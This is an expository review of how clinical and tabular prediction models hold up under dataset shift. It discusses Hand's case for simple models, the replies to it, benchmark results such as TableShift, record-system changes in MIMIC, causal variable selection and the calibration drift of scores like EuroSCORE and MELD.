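The correlation is usually much higher than this minimum. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the same four predictors, it is 0.98, so the two totals would rank patients in nearly the same order. Rounding a regression's coefficients to whole points changes them much less than making them all equal does, which helps explain why point scores lose so little discrimination. The result applies to ranking, not to calibration.

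Equal weights can also do better if the relation between predictors and outcome changes. Suppose the best weights in the example reverse, so that the predictor with a weight of 0.4 should now have 0.1, and so on. The total from the old weights then has a correlation of 0.92 with the new best total, while the equally weighted total still has a correlation of 0.98. Hand quotes similar advice from Hoadley, who warns modellers not to make any variable dominant because its relation to the outcome may change. But equal weights predict less well when the best weights stay the same, and they don't help a model that leaves out an important predictor.

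### The bank-loan test

Hand's direct evidence that complex models age faster comes from a large British bank's data on 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans between 1993 and 1997. Of these customers, 8.86% turned out to be bad risks. Hand used 17 predictors to build a linear rule and a classification tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers. He then tested both, unchanged, on every second customer up to the 60,000th. Because there were few bad customers, he weighted errors on them more heavily than errors on good ones.

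The tree was more accurate at first, but its lead began to fade noticeably around the 40,000th customer. The bank would have had to wait two years to learn which of the first 5,000 customers repaid their loans. By then it would have been considering roughly its 40,000th applicant, so the tree would have come into use at about the time its advantage was fading. A hospital that wants to predict one-year survival faces a similar delay, because its most recent patients with known outcomes date from a year earlier.

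In this test the tree lost more accuracy than the linear rule, but Hand does not report that it became clearly worse than the linear rule. The test compared one tree with one linear rule on one non-medical dataset. It also didn't test interpretability, since a small tree is interpretable too. The result supports Hand's claim about complexity but provides little evidence about how a neural network would compare with a point score in a hospital.

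### The replies to Hand

In *Comment*, one of several replies the journal published with the paper, Friedman (2006) accepts most of Hand's premises but not his conclusion. They disagree partly about how to compare error rates. On the breast-tumour data, the linear rule achieved 96% of the possible improvement but made 46% more errors than the best method. It made at least 45% more errors in six of the ten datasets. Friedman thinks the number of errors matters more, because a post office whose software misreads twice as many postcodes pays twice as much to redirect the mail. He adds that flexible models may estimate probabilities better even when they make about as many wrong classifications, a benefit that error rates don't measure. This matters in medicine, where doctors often use the predicted risk itself.

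Friedman's main objection to the third premise is that modellers can control a modern model's complexity. Most methods have a setting that limits how closely the model fits its training data (regularization). Modellers usually choose this limit by testing on held-out data without dataset shift, so one who expects shift can choose a stricter limit. Friedman sees no reason to expect an older method to withstand change better than a modern one with a strict limit. Older methods can even be too flexible, as when ordinary logistic regression fails completely on data with many more predictors than patients, such as some genetic data.

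In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) concedes that older methods limit complexity by an arbitrary amount that may be wrong. He defends a narrower claim, that simple models are better when nobody knows what will change. He argues that nobody then knows how strictly to limit a modern model's complexity either. But this shows only that the modern model may be no better than the old one. To show that the old one is better, Hand still needs the premise that fine detail changes first.

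*Elaboration on Two Points Raised* (Holte, 2006) provides more evidence of diminishing returns. On 15 datasets, a decision tree with one question was on average 16.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class. Adding a second question increased accuracy by another 5.4 points on average. In four datasets, though, the second question added more than the first, so stopping after one question would have missed most of the available gain.

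Holte also disagrees that uncertainty about the future makes small differences between models irrelevant. If the unknowns are the event rate and the cost of each kind of error, analysts can combine them into one number between 0 and 1 and plot each model's expected cost against it. On a Japanese credit dataset, a one-question tree had a lower expected cost than a larger tree when this number was above about 0.45, and a higher expected cost when it was below. A hospital could use such a plot to choose a model for the event rates it expects. Holte agrees that the method can't handle some shifts, such as a change in the characteristics of patients who have the outcome.

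Stine (2006), in *Comment*, shows that an invented example can support the opposite of diminishing returns, with each added predictor contributing more than the last. His four predictors are equally correlated with the outcome, but they contain errors that cancel out when all four are added together. One predictor explains 3% of the variance, two explain 11%, three explain 24%, and four explain all of it. Hand answers that diminishing returns are still the norm in real data. Stine also asked for a range of real cases in which complex models had failed, but Hand says these wouldn't settle the matter, because a critic could always build an even more elaborate model to handle the particular change.

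Stine describes one failure of his own, a model he helped a company develop to identify job applicants who were likely to succeed. The model passed the usual tests but turned out to be a disappointment. The company needed two years to find out which employees had succeeded, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasize the questions the model relied on, which probably changed what the answers measured. Stine doubts that any model would have done well under these conditions. A hospital could similarly change what its data measure if it redesigned its admission form around the items in a risk score.

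Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, reports that credit scorers share Hand's preference. Their oldest data are often three years old when a model comes into use, and lenders may then keep it for three years or more. Credit scorers tend to believe that the separate effects of predictors are more stable than interactions between them, so they usually include an interaction only when they can explain it. This evidence comes from professional experience, not a controlled test. As a compromise, Gayler suggests fitting a linear model first and then using a tree to predict its errors. If the tree goes out of date, most of the prediction still comes from the linear model.

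### Simple models with the wrong shape

Gayler and Hand both recognize that a change in case mix need not harm a model with the correct functional form, but that a simple model may have the wrong form.

Suppose that x measures how ill a patient is, from 0 to 1, and that the true risk of death is x². A hospital develops a model on patients with x spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. The best straight line through their risks is 0.5x − 0.042. It fits these patients well, with errors of at most about 4 percentage points. The hospital then begins to admit sicker patients, with x spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The line predicts an average risk of 0.33 for them, but their true average risk is 0.58. For the sickest patients, it predicts 0.46 when the true risk is 1.

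A decision tree does even worse on these patients. It groups them with the sickest patients in its development data, whose risk was no more than 0.25, so it predicts at most about 0.25 for all of them. A flexible model cannot learn the shape of a curve where it has no data. A regression with an x² term would predict every patient's risk correctly, but only if the modeller knew to include the term.

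The result is different if the development data cover the whole range from 0 to 1. A tree fitted to enough patients can then approximate the curve closely everywhere, but the best straight line, x − 0.167, has the wrong shape. Its average prediction is exactly right for the original population, so comparing averages would not reveal the problem. If the hospital later treats mainly patients with x between 0.9 and 1, the line predicts an average risk of 0.78 when the true average is 0.90. If most patients have x between 0.4 and 0.6, it predicts 0.33 when the true average is 0.25. Davis and colleagues found that case mix also matters in practice when they studied drift in hospital mortality models.

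The straight line therefore fails under a shift that a flexible model with enough data would handle. It fails because it is too crude, so an additive model, which is interpretable but fits a curve for each predictor, would also avoid the problem.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested how such curves perform where data are missing. They compared LightGBM, a widely used form of boosted trees, with their own additive model, which has a smooth curve for each predictor and a surface for each pair of predictors. They used a search algorithm to find a region in the middle of each dataset that was especially hard to predict from the rest of the data. They then trained both models without that region and tested them on it.

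The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM in 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. Accuracy was measured by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains, and the additive model's R² fell by 0.25 less on average (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49). Two datasets account for more than half of the total difference, and the median difference was 0.12. Smooth curves seem to fill gaps better than a tree's steps. But the datasets covered subjects like house prices and aircraft wing noise, and the missing regions were surrounded by data, unlike the sicker patients in the example above. The additive model is also much harder to read than a point score, because with ten predictors it would have ten curves and 45 surfaces.

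### Evidence from TableShift

Gardner and colleagues' benchmark, TableShift, allows a broader test of Hand's argument on real shifts. Its 15 tasks come from health, lending, education and other fields, and each applies models to a new group, such as people in another region or patients with another type of insurance. Gardner and colleagues ran 19 methods on it, including boosted trees, neural networks and several techniques designed to withstand dataset shift. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and chose among them without using data from the new group.

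Accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.81, but this doesn't show that the best method on a given task usually remained the best. The figure combines all the tasks, and some are much easier than others. Every method classifies nearly 99% of patients correctly in the sepsis task before the shift, and none reaches 70% in the hospital readmission task. Much of the correlation may therefore come from easy tasks staying easy after the shift.

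Models also lost more accuracy when the event rate changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. A regression that used only accuracy before the shift and the change in the event rate explained more than 99% of the variation in accuracy afterwards. Methods designed for changes in the event rate did not remove the losses.

The table below compares CatBoost, the boosted-tree method that did best on average after the shift, with a plain neural network and a rule that predicts "no" for everyone. It covers the seven tasks about illness and hospital care and lists the figure before the shift first.

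| Task and what changes | Event rate | Accuracy of always predicting "no" | CatBoost | Plain neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (length of stay) | 1.2% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% | 98.8% → 92.5% |
| High blood lead in children (poverty level) | 2.9% → 8.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% | 97.1% → 92.0% |
| Death in hospital after intensive care admission (insurance) | 8.5% → 12.4% | 91.5% → 87.6% | 93.4% → 89.2% | 91.2% → 87.7% |
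| Diabetes (race) | 12.7% → 17.4% | 87.3% → 82.6% | 87.7% → 83.3% | 87.7% → 83.2% |
| Longer intensive care stay (insurance) | 39.8% → 45.6% | 60.2% → 54.4% | 71.0% → 67.4% | 59.9% → 54.4% |
| Readmission of diabetic patients (admission source) | 41.6% → 49.4% | 58.4% → 50.6% | 65.9% → 61.8% | 64.8% → 61.2% |
| High blood pressure (body mass index) | 40.2% → 58.4% | 59.8% → 41.6% | 67.0% → 59.9% | 66.4% → 58.3% |

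On sepsis and childhood lead, both models are exactly as accurate as the rule that predicts "no" for everyone, and so are nearly all the other methods. Their accuracy fell because the event became more common, and the fall doesn't indicate whether they still rank patients well. A model can be useful for ranking even if it never predicts a risk above 50%, but accuracy at that threshold doesn't measure ranking.

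The other tasks are more informative, and they don't support a simple rule that complex models lose more accuracy. For deaths in hospital, LightGBM had the highest accuracy before the shift, 94.6%, and fell by 6.3 points to 88.3%. The plain neural network fell by only 3.5 points, but still ended lower, at 87.7%. For high blood pressure, LightGBM fell by 4.4 points and XGBoost by 8.3, although both are boosted trees. Their losses differed by more than those of CatBoost and the neural network did on this task.

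Gardner and colleagues found weak evidence that some of the techniques designed for robustness reduced the shift gap, mainly by lowering accuracy before the shift. Whether the gap is smaller also depends on which model the technique is compared with. On the nine tasks where CORAL ran, which aims to make a neural network represent data from different groups similarly, its average accuracy fell 4.7 points, from 82.4% to 77.7%. CatBoost's fell 3.5 points on the same tasks, from 85.3% to 81.8%.

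TableShift is a limited test of Hand's argument. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which boosted trees lost accuracy, and for some tasks they chose the split with the largest loss, so the sizes of the losses are not typical. More importantly, none of the 19 methods was a point score or a plain regression, so the benchmark can't show whether a simple clinical score would have lost less accuracy.

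### Tabular benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies fill only part of this gap. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models on three of the TableShift tasks. They measured AUROC instead of accuracy, which makes the childhood lead task informative. AUROC fell the most on that task, by up to 0.060, so the models did get worse at ranking children. Models with higher AUROCs before the shift still tended to have higher ones afterwards. Like TableShift, the study included no plain regression.

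In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods, including logistic regression, small trees and explainable boosting machines, on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, they also created test sets in which the event was between half and twice as common as in the original data. Without a shift, explainable boosting machines did slightly better than the other methods on these outcomes, and most of the others performed about equally well. The comparison included no black-box models, so the study can't show whether interpretable models hold up better than black boxes.

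Differences among black boxes give Hand's argument some indirect support. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) discusses the TabReD benchmark, which compares data in its original time order with the same data randomly shuffled. Methods that predict by looking up similar past cases did very well on ordinary benchmarks, but they lost much more performance than plain neural networks when the data shifted over time. These lookup methods rely heavily on the details of individual past cases, which Hand expects to go out of date. But the plain neural networks that held up better are also black boxes, so the result doesn't favour models that people can read.

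One of the few direct comparisons of a linear regression with a black box comes from laboratory biology. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested ridge regression, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, and XGBoost on gene-activity data. The two models did about equally well when trained on one human cell line and tested on another, and both did poorly when trained on measurements from day 2 and tested on measurements from day 7. The study attributes the poor results to a change in how the cells were responding, which neither model could predict from the earlier data.

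## Whether the choice of variables matters more than the type of model

In the gene-activity study, the ridge regression and the boosted trees had the same inputs and did badly on the same later measurements. Perhaps a model's inputs matter more than how it combines them. On this view, point scores stay accurate because they use a few quantities that mean much the same in every hospital, such as age and blood pressure, and leave out variables that reflect how one hospital keeps its records. But if a neural network using the same quantities stayed accurate for as long, interpretability would not be the reason that the scores do.

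### A change of record system

The clearest evidence comes from *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), which used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To protect privacy, the public version moves each patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200, so most studies mix patients from different years. Nestor and colleagues obtained the real years, which let them train models on earlier patients and test them on later ones. The test period included 2008, when the hospital switched its record system from CareVue to MetaVision.

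The study included 21,877 patients' first intensive-care stays, each lasting at least 36 hours. The models used data from the first 24 hours to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care, which happened in 7.4% of stays, and whether the stay would last more than three days. The inputs were seven demographic variables and 181 laboratory results and vital signs, each with its own code in the record system.

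CareVue stored heart rate under code 211, and MetaVision stored it under code 220045. A model trained before 2008 learned how values under 211 relate to the risk of death, but its training data had no values under 220045. Suppose a regression adds 0.02 to the log-odds of death for each extra beat per minute. The predicted odds of death are then 3.3 times as high for a patient with a heart rate of 140 as for an otherwise identical patient with a heart rate of 80. After the switch, code 211 is empty for both patients. If the software fills the gap with an average value, the regression gives them the same risk, although heart rate is as informative as before.

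The models also received a marker for whether staff had taken each measurement in each hour, and the time since the last measurement. When a model used only the old codes, the new records appeared to contain no pulse measurements for any patient.

Nestor and colleagues used expert knowledge to group the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, then converted the values to common units and averaged them. Codes 211 and 220045 both became "heart rate", and three ways of measuring blood sugar became one variable. They then compared logistic regression, a random forest and two neural networks that read the data hour by hour, called LSTM and GRU-D. GRU-D is designed for records with gaps. For each year from 2003, they retrained every model on all the earlier years and tested it on that year's patients.

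The table gives AUROCs for predicting death. The first two columns of figures come from a test that mixed all the years at random. The last two give the largest fall in AUROC between 2003 and any later year.

| Model | Years mixed, 181 codes | Years mixed, 68 concepts | Largest fall, 181 codes | Largest fall, 68 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
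| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Grouping the codes reduced the largest fall for every model. The reduction was 0.23 for the random forest, more than the difference between any two models with the same inputs. It was 0.09 to 0.12 for the other three, comparable with the differences between types of model. So the inputs mattered a great deal, but the type of model mattered too, and the regression had the smallest fall with either set of inputs.

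With the raw codes, the regression's smaller fall was little advantage because it started so low. Its AUROC averaged 0.64 over the test years, against 0.76 for the random forest. With the 68 concepts, the regression's stability was an advantage. On the other outcome, a long stay, the regression with grouped inputs never fell below its 2003 level, but neither did GRU-D, a black box.

This regression was hardly interpretable, though. It received three numbers for each concept in each of 24 hours, or about 4,900 inputs, and no clinician could follow a sum that long. Its stability supports Hand's preference for linear models more than it supports a preference for interpretable ones.

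Retraining did not quickly repair the models that used raw codes, even though each new year added more data in the new format. Only GRU-D began to recover, after about two years. Grouping the codes automatically, by matching their text descriptions to a medical dictionary, helped the regression and GRU-D somewhat but not the other two models. The expert grouping worked better, but it applies only to this database, so another hospital would need its own.

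A point score leaves the work of matching software codes to clinical concepts to the person who fills it in. A nurse who calculates NEWS2 takes the patient's pulse and doesn't need to know which code the software uses for it. A black-box model can get the same protection against code changes if someone maintains a table that translates codes into clinical concepts. The practical advantage of a short score is that after a software update, a hospital can check a table of seven entries more easily than one of 181.

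### Using fewer variables

Nestor and colleagues gave the variables more stable definitions but kept nearly all the information in them. *Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods for Preserving Machine Learning Performance* instead tested, in 2023, whether a model maintains its performance for longer with fewer variables. The study used MIMIC-IV, a later version of the same database. It trained logistic regressions on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 to predict death in hospital, a long stay, sepsis and the need for a ventilator, then tested them on patients from 2017 to 2019.

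The regression with all the variables was significantly worse at predicting long stays and sepsis in the later patients than in the early ones. Two methods of choosing variables kept only 3.7% to 12.6% of them. One was a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and the other removes variables and retrains the model. The smaller models did about as well as the full one on both early and later patients, so using fewer variables gave no protection against the shift.

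When the researchers refitted these small models to the 2017–2019 patients, keeping the variables chosen a decade earlier, the models generally did as well as new models with every variable available. The variables were still informative, but their coefficients were out of date. A hospital with a short score may therefore be able to keep its list of items and update only the points.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates the effect of such a shift with an example of 100 patients admitted to intensive care between 2017 and 2019, 11 of whom have sepsis. With a 10% risk threshold for changing care, a model trained on patients from 2008 to 2010 would miss one more of the 11 sepsis cases and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89 patients than it would with patients from its own period.

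### Learning a hospital's habits

A model can also learn patterns specific to one hospital even when the record format stays the same. The best-known cases are from medical imaging. A neural network that reads X-rays receives every pixel, so nobody chooses its variables. If one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another and its machines print a distinctive mark in the corner of each image, the network can predict pneumonia partly by recognising the mark, which researchers call shortcut learning. It will do well on a random split of images from both hospitals and badly at a third, where the mark is absent or means something else. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied a pneumonia detector that performed unevenly across hospitals, and in 2021 DeGrave and colleagues reported that systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned shortcuts.

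A point score cannot use such marks, because its makers choose each item by name, and neither can a neural network that receives only the same items. But some habits affect even a single, well-chosen variable. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied one such habit, the decision about whom to test.

Doctors can confirm some heart disease only with an invasive test, so researchers know the diagnosis only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Suppose one such disease has two forms, only one of which is visible on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In an invented population, 10% of patients have the invisible form, whether their ECG is normal or abnormal. Another 30% of those with an abnormal ECG have the visible form. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with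 a normal ECG, they test 80% of those with the invisible form, because of their symptoms, and 5% of the rest.

| ECG | Patients | Tested | Disease among tested | Disease among untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 125 | 64% | 2% |
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 900 | 40% | 40% |

A model that learns from the tested patients will assign a higher risk to a normal ECG than to an abnormal one. This is correct for the tested patients but ranks the untested ones in the wrong order. The error occurs even though the model has only one yes-or-no input, so interpretability by itself offers no protection. Schubert and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with a single input and exactly correct risks for the tested patients. When 70% of the cases were invisible and testing was fully targeted, the AUROC among untested patients was 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

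They also found it in real data from an American emergency department. They trained three large neural networks on the ECGs of patients who had an invasive test of their arteries within ten days, to predict which of them would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among these tested patients, the AUROCs were 0.740 to 0.770. They then applied the networks to 65,854 emergency visits after which doctors ordered neither this test nor a stress test, and compared the predictions with deaths and serious cardiac events over the next 30 days. For these visits, the AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478.

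The two sets of figures use different outcomes, because nobody knows which untested patients had blocked arteries. This difference could explain weaker predictions but is less likely to explain reversed ones. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, each to recognise a different diagnosis, and applied them to the same untested Americans. Models for three overlapping types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.310. Serious events occurred in 34.3% of the tenth of patients it ranked lowest and 5.7% of the tenth it ranked highest.

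These models had the same type of input and the same training method, so the difference between them came from the choice of outcome. Developers of point scores face the same choice whenever they use a diagnosis that depends on a doctor's decision to test.

One possible safeguard is to remove every trace of doctors' decisions from a model's inputs. Jeanselme and colleagues tested this on 31,692 intensive-care patients, using the results of 21 laboratory tests. They trained one version of each model on patients admitted on weekdays and another on an equal number admitted at weekends, then tested both on the same weekend patients. The transfer loss is the difference between the two versions' C statistics, which measures how much discrimination a model loses by being trained on patients from a different setting.

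A neural network given only the test results had an overall transfer loss of 0.016, compared with 0.011 for one that was also given which tests were missing and how long ago staff had taken the last one. Jeanselme and colleagues' own network, which must also predict when the next test will happen and which test it will be, had the same loss of 0.011. They conclude that ignoring the pattern of testing makes models transfer less well. The evidence for this is thin, because each loss has a standard deviation of about 0.01, and the first two networks had almost the same loss for 30-day survival. But the results don't support the common belief that leaving out the testing pattern makes a model more robust.

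### Whether causes travel better

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a model should use only the causes of the outcome. They start from the idea that a cause keeps its effect when other things change, while a symptom or test result can lose its connection with the disease.

For example, a hospital wants to estimate the extent of a patient's kidney damage, Y. Years of high blood pressure, C, cause the damage, and the level of a substance in the blood, S, rises because of it. On suitable scales,

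Y = C + e and S = Y + u

where e and u are independent random errors with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best estimate from the cause alone is C, and its average squared error is 1. The best estimate from both variables is C + (S − C) / 2, and its average squared error is only 0.5, because the blood test reveals some of the damage that blood pressure doesn't explain.

Suppose the laboratory at another hospital reports values of S that are higher by b for every patient. The estimate from the cause still has an average squared error of 1, but the error of the estimate that uses the blood test becomes 0.5 + b² / 4. Using the blood test is therefore better only when b is below about 1.41.

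According to the theory behind causal models, if the shift can be arbitrarily large, b has no limit and the model that uses only causes has the smallest possible worst-case error. This result assumes that the data include all the direct causes, that these causes affect the outcome in the same way everywhere, and that only the other relationships or the values of the inputs change.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether choosing causal variables helps in practice. They used 16 prediction tasks, 14 from TableShift, and sorted the variables using published research and a doctor's advice. They called a variable causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A broader "arguably causal" set added variables that might be causes and variables that both affect the outcome and are affected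 by it. For diabetes, the causal variables include education and past smoking. Obesity is arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure is in neither set, because they regard it as a consequence of diabetes.

| Health task | All variables | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 |
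| Death in hospital after intensive care admission | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Longer intensive care stay | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| High blood lead in children | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |

The researchers trained about 42,000 models, using boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for robustness on each set of variables. In all 16 tasks, including these seven, the models with every variable had the highest accuracy both before and after the shift, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal variables came next, and those with the causal variables came last.

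Using only the causal variables did not reduce the shift gap either. In seven of the 16 tasks, models with all the variables lost significantly less accuracy than models with only the causal ones. The causal models lost less accuracy only when predicting death in hospital, where they predicted that everyone would survive.

Consequences of the outcome also improved accuracy after the shift, although the theory treats them as the riskiest inputs. Five tasks, including predicting diabetes and high blood pressure, had such variables, and adding them to the causal variables helped in all five. Methods that automatically search for stable relationships did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal variables.

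Some of the 16 comparisons are not very informative, because accuracy barely distinguishes between models on the sepsis and childhood lead tasks, as the TableShift results showed. Nastl and Hardt's conclusions also held when they used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the groups with and without the outcome. To check their sorting of the variables, they removed causal variables one at a time and, in most tasks, tried 500 random subsets of the variables. They found subsets that beat the full set only in a task about pupils' answers in an online learning program.

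The narrow causal set is also very different from the variables in a point score. For predicting death in hospital, it consists of age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. The vital signs used in NEWS2 belong to the arguably causal set, since they reflect how ill the patient is but also influence treatment. The results are therefore strong evidence against restricting a model to variables that are certainly causes, but weaker evidence about a score made of age and vital signs. The shift gap for the arguably causal set was indistinguishable from that for the full set in 15 of the 16 tasks.

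Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory. They think its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs, and that supporters of causal methods now need to produce real datasets on which the methods succeed. The two candidates they suggest are the prediction of deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and, if the 68 clinical concepts reflect causal relationships, the change of record system that Nestor and colleagues studied.

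The second candidate seems doubtful as evidence for causal models. Grouping two codes for heart rate restores a measurement that the model had lost, which would help just as much if the variable were purely a symptom and not a cause of death. But Nestor and colleagues' result does show a limit to the advice to use every variable. Using all 181 raw codes led to the largest losses in their study. In the health tasks that Nastl and Hardt describe in detail, the shift is to people of another race, weight or type of insurance, not to a new record system.

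### When knowing the causes helps

More recently, researchers have mostly looked for a compromise. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) describes cDEEP, a neural network for intensive care that uses only variables a search algorithm has identified as causes. The researchers trained it on patients aged up to 75 and tested it on older ones, and separately trained it on admissions before 2014 and tested it on later ones. The network predicted well for the older patients, but a version that kept the non-causal variables was even more accurate and beat the competing methods in most cases. This agrees with Nastl and Hardt's results, although the study was meant to show the value of causal variables.

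*Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) makes a similar point about biomarkers, which may be very informative about a disease without causing it. Its method keeps them but penalises a model for relying on a variable much more than the variable's estimated causal effect justifies. The size of the penalty sets the balance between accuracy on patients like those in the training data and protection against dataset shift.

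The right balance depends on the size of the shift, as in the kidney example, and a hospital usually doesn't know b in advance. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, asked how many of its own patients with known outcomes a hospital would need to choose well. They imagine a skin cancer model moved to a population with different skin tones. The causes of the cancer should predict it as before, one symptom will look different, and a second symptom may or may not have changed. The candidates are a model that uses only the causes and a model that adds the second symptom, and only data from the new population can show which is better.

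For linear regression, they proved that the number of local patients needed is roughly proportional to log(k) / Δ, where k is the number of candidate models and Δ is the difference in average squared error between the best candidate and its nearest rival. If the difference is half as large, the hospital needs twice as many patients. With far fewer patients than needed, no method can reliably pick the better model. Because the number grows only with the logarithm of k, considering many candidates requires few extra patients, so even partial knowledge of the causes can help. Large shifts tend to produce large differences between the candidates, which makes the choice easier when it matters most.

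The proof requires enough data from the original hospital to estimate each candidate well, and populations whose inputs don't differ too much. Kostin and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. The available data usually aren't enough to identify which relationships are stable, and a model restricted to the stable ones may predict poorly.

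## Comparisons over time

Researchers measure the combined effect of dataset shifts at a hospital over the years by testing an unchanged model on each later year's patients. They have done this for several widely used scores and, less often, for regressions and black-box models side by side.

### Scores that have aged

Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper summarises how EuroSCORE performed in 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died in hospital and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By 2011, mortality had fallen to 2.8%, but the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths therefore fell from 0.73 to 0.37.

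The predictions rose because patients were older, more of them had recently had a heart attack, and fewer needed only a bypass. EuroSCORE counts all of these changes as extra risk, but fewer patients died because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved. The same improvements may have made surgeons more willing to operate on frail patients, which would have raised the predictions further. This overprediction is a serious fault in a benchmark, because in 2011 a surgical unit with 5.6% mortality, twice the average, would still have seemed to be doing better than expected.

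The overestimation kept growing. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* follows a complete national series of operations up to 2016. Among patients in their seventies, average predicted mortality rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while actual mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%. Among those aged 80 or over, predicted mortality rose from 14.2% to 15.0% while actual mortality fell from 8.9% to 4.4%. By the last year, the score predicted more than three times as many deaths as occurred in each group.

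Yet EuroSCORE still ranked patients well. In the British and Irish data, its C statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. The same seems true of its successor, EuroSCORE II. A meta-analysis two years after its release found discrimination of 0.792, and *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* reports about 0.8 in recent studies.

Data from a registry of intensive-care units in Silesia, Poland, suggest why ranking can survive so much change. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* compared different periods between 2010 and 2020. After adjustment for other factors, 15 of 37 associations with death differed significantly between periods. But when researchers tested a model on patients from outside its own period, it discriminated as well as before, its calibration slope stayed close to 1, and only the intercept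 changed. Some associations had grown stronger and others weaker, so the errors partly cancelled out. The paper calls this "level drift", a change in overall risk that leaves the relative weights roughly right, and contrasts it with "structural drift", in which the weights go out of date. Hand's calculations with equal weights also suggest that ranking can survive changes in the weights.

MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, may have lost discrimination as well. It combines a few blood tests into a score that transplant services use to decide who gets the next donor liver. *The decreasing predictive power of MELD in an era of changing etiology* (2019) examined 120,156 patients who joined the American waiting list between 2002 and 2016. MELD's C statistic for death within 90 days fell from 0.80 in 2003 to 0.70 in 2015.

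Kwong, Mannalithara and Kim (2019) objected in a published reply that these values don't match earlier estimates. The dispute is partly about patients who leave the list. Suppose someone with a very high score gets a liver on day 10 and is alive on day 90. An analysis that counts this person as a survivor treats the high score as a mistake, although the patient might well have died without the transplant. Harrell's version of the C statistic accounts for how long each patient was under observation. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* reports that MELD's discrimination by this measure is 0.84, which is not significantly different from its value in 2002.

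However, *Estimation of Mortality on the Wait List* also used Harrell's statistic and found a fall, from 0.82 among 23,852 candidates in 2000–2004 to 0.72 among 13,912 in 2011–2012. Mahmud and Goldberg (2019), in *Declining predictive performance of the MELD*, accept the decline but note that deaths on the waiting list kept falling. They take this as a sign that transplant centres were also using other tools to identify urgent patients. A score that guides treatment will also look less accurate the better doctors use it, because if they save the patients it marks as urgent, most of the remaining deaths will be ones it did not predict.

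These histories show that a simple score can become badly outdated, mainly in its calibration, but not whether a black-box model from the same year would have done better.

### American veterans, 2003 to 2013

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, compared seven regression and machine-learning models over time. They developed the models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to predict whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, while in hospital. They then tested all seven, unchanged, on admissions from each of the next nine years.

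Discrimination remained stable in every model, with C statistics of roughly 0.75, but calibration worsened. The share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, so a model that kept predicting an average of 7.7% would have been 24% too high by the end. All seven models overpredicted. The overprediction grew over time in the regressions but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network, which also remained well calibrated over ranges of risk that covered more of the admissions.

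The falling rate of kidney injury can't explain the difference between the methods, because they were all applied to the same patients. Davis and colleagues found that the methods' results diverged when the associations between predictors and outcome changed (structural drift, in the Silesian paper's terms). According to Hand's argument, this change should have harmed the flexible models' performance more.

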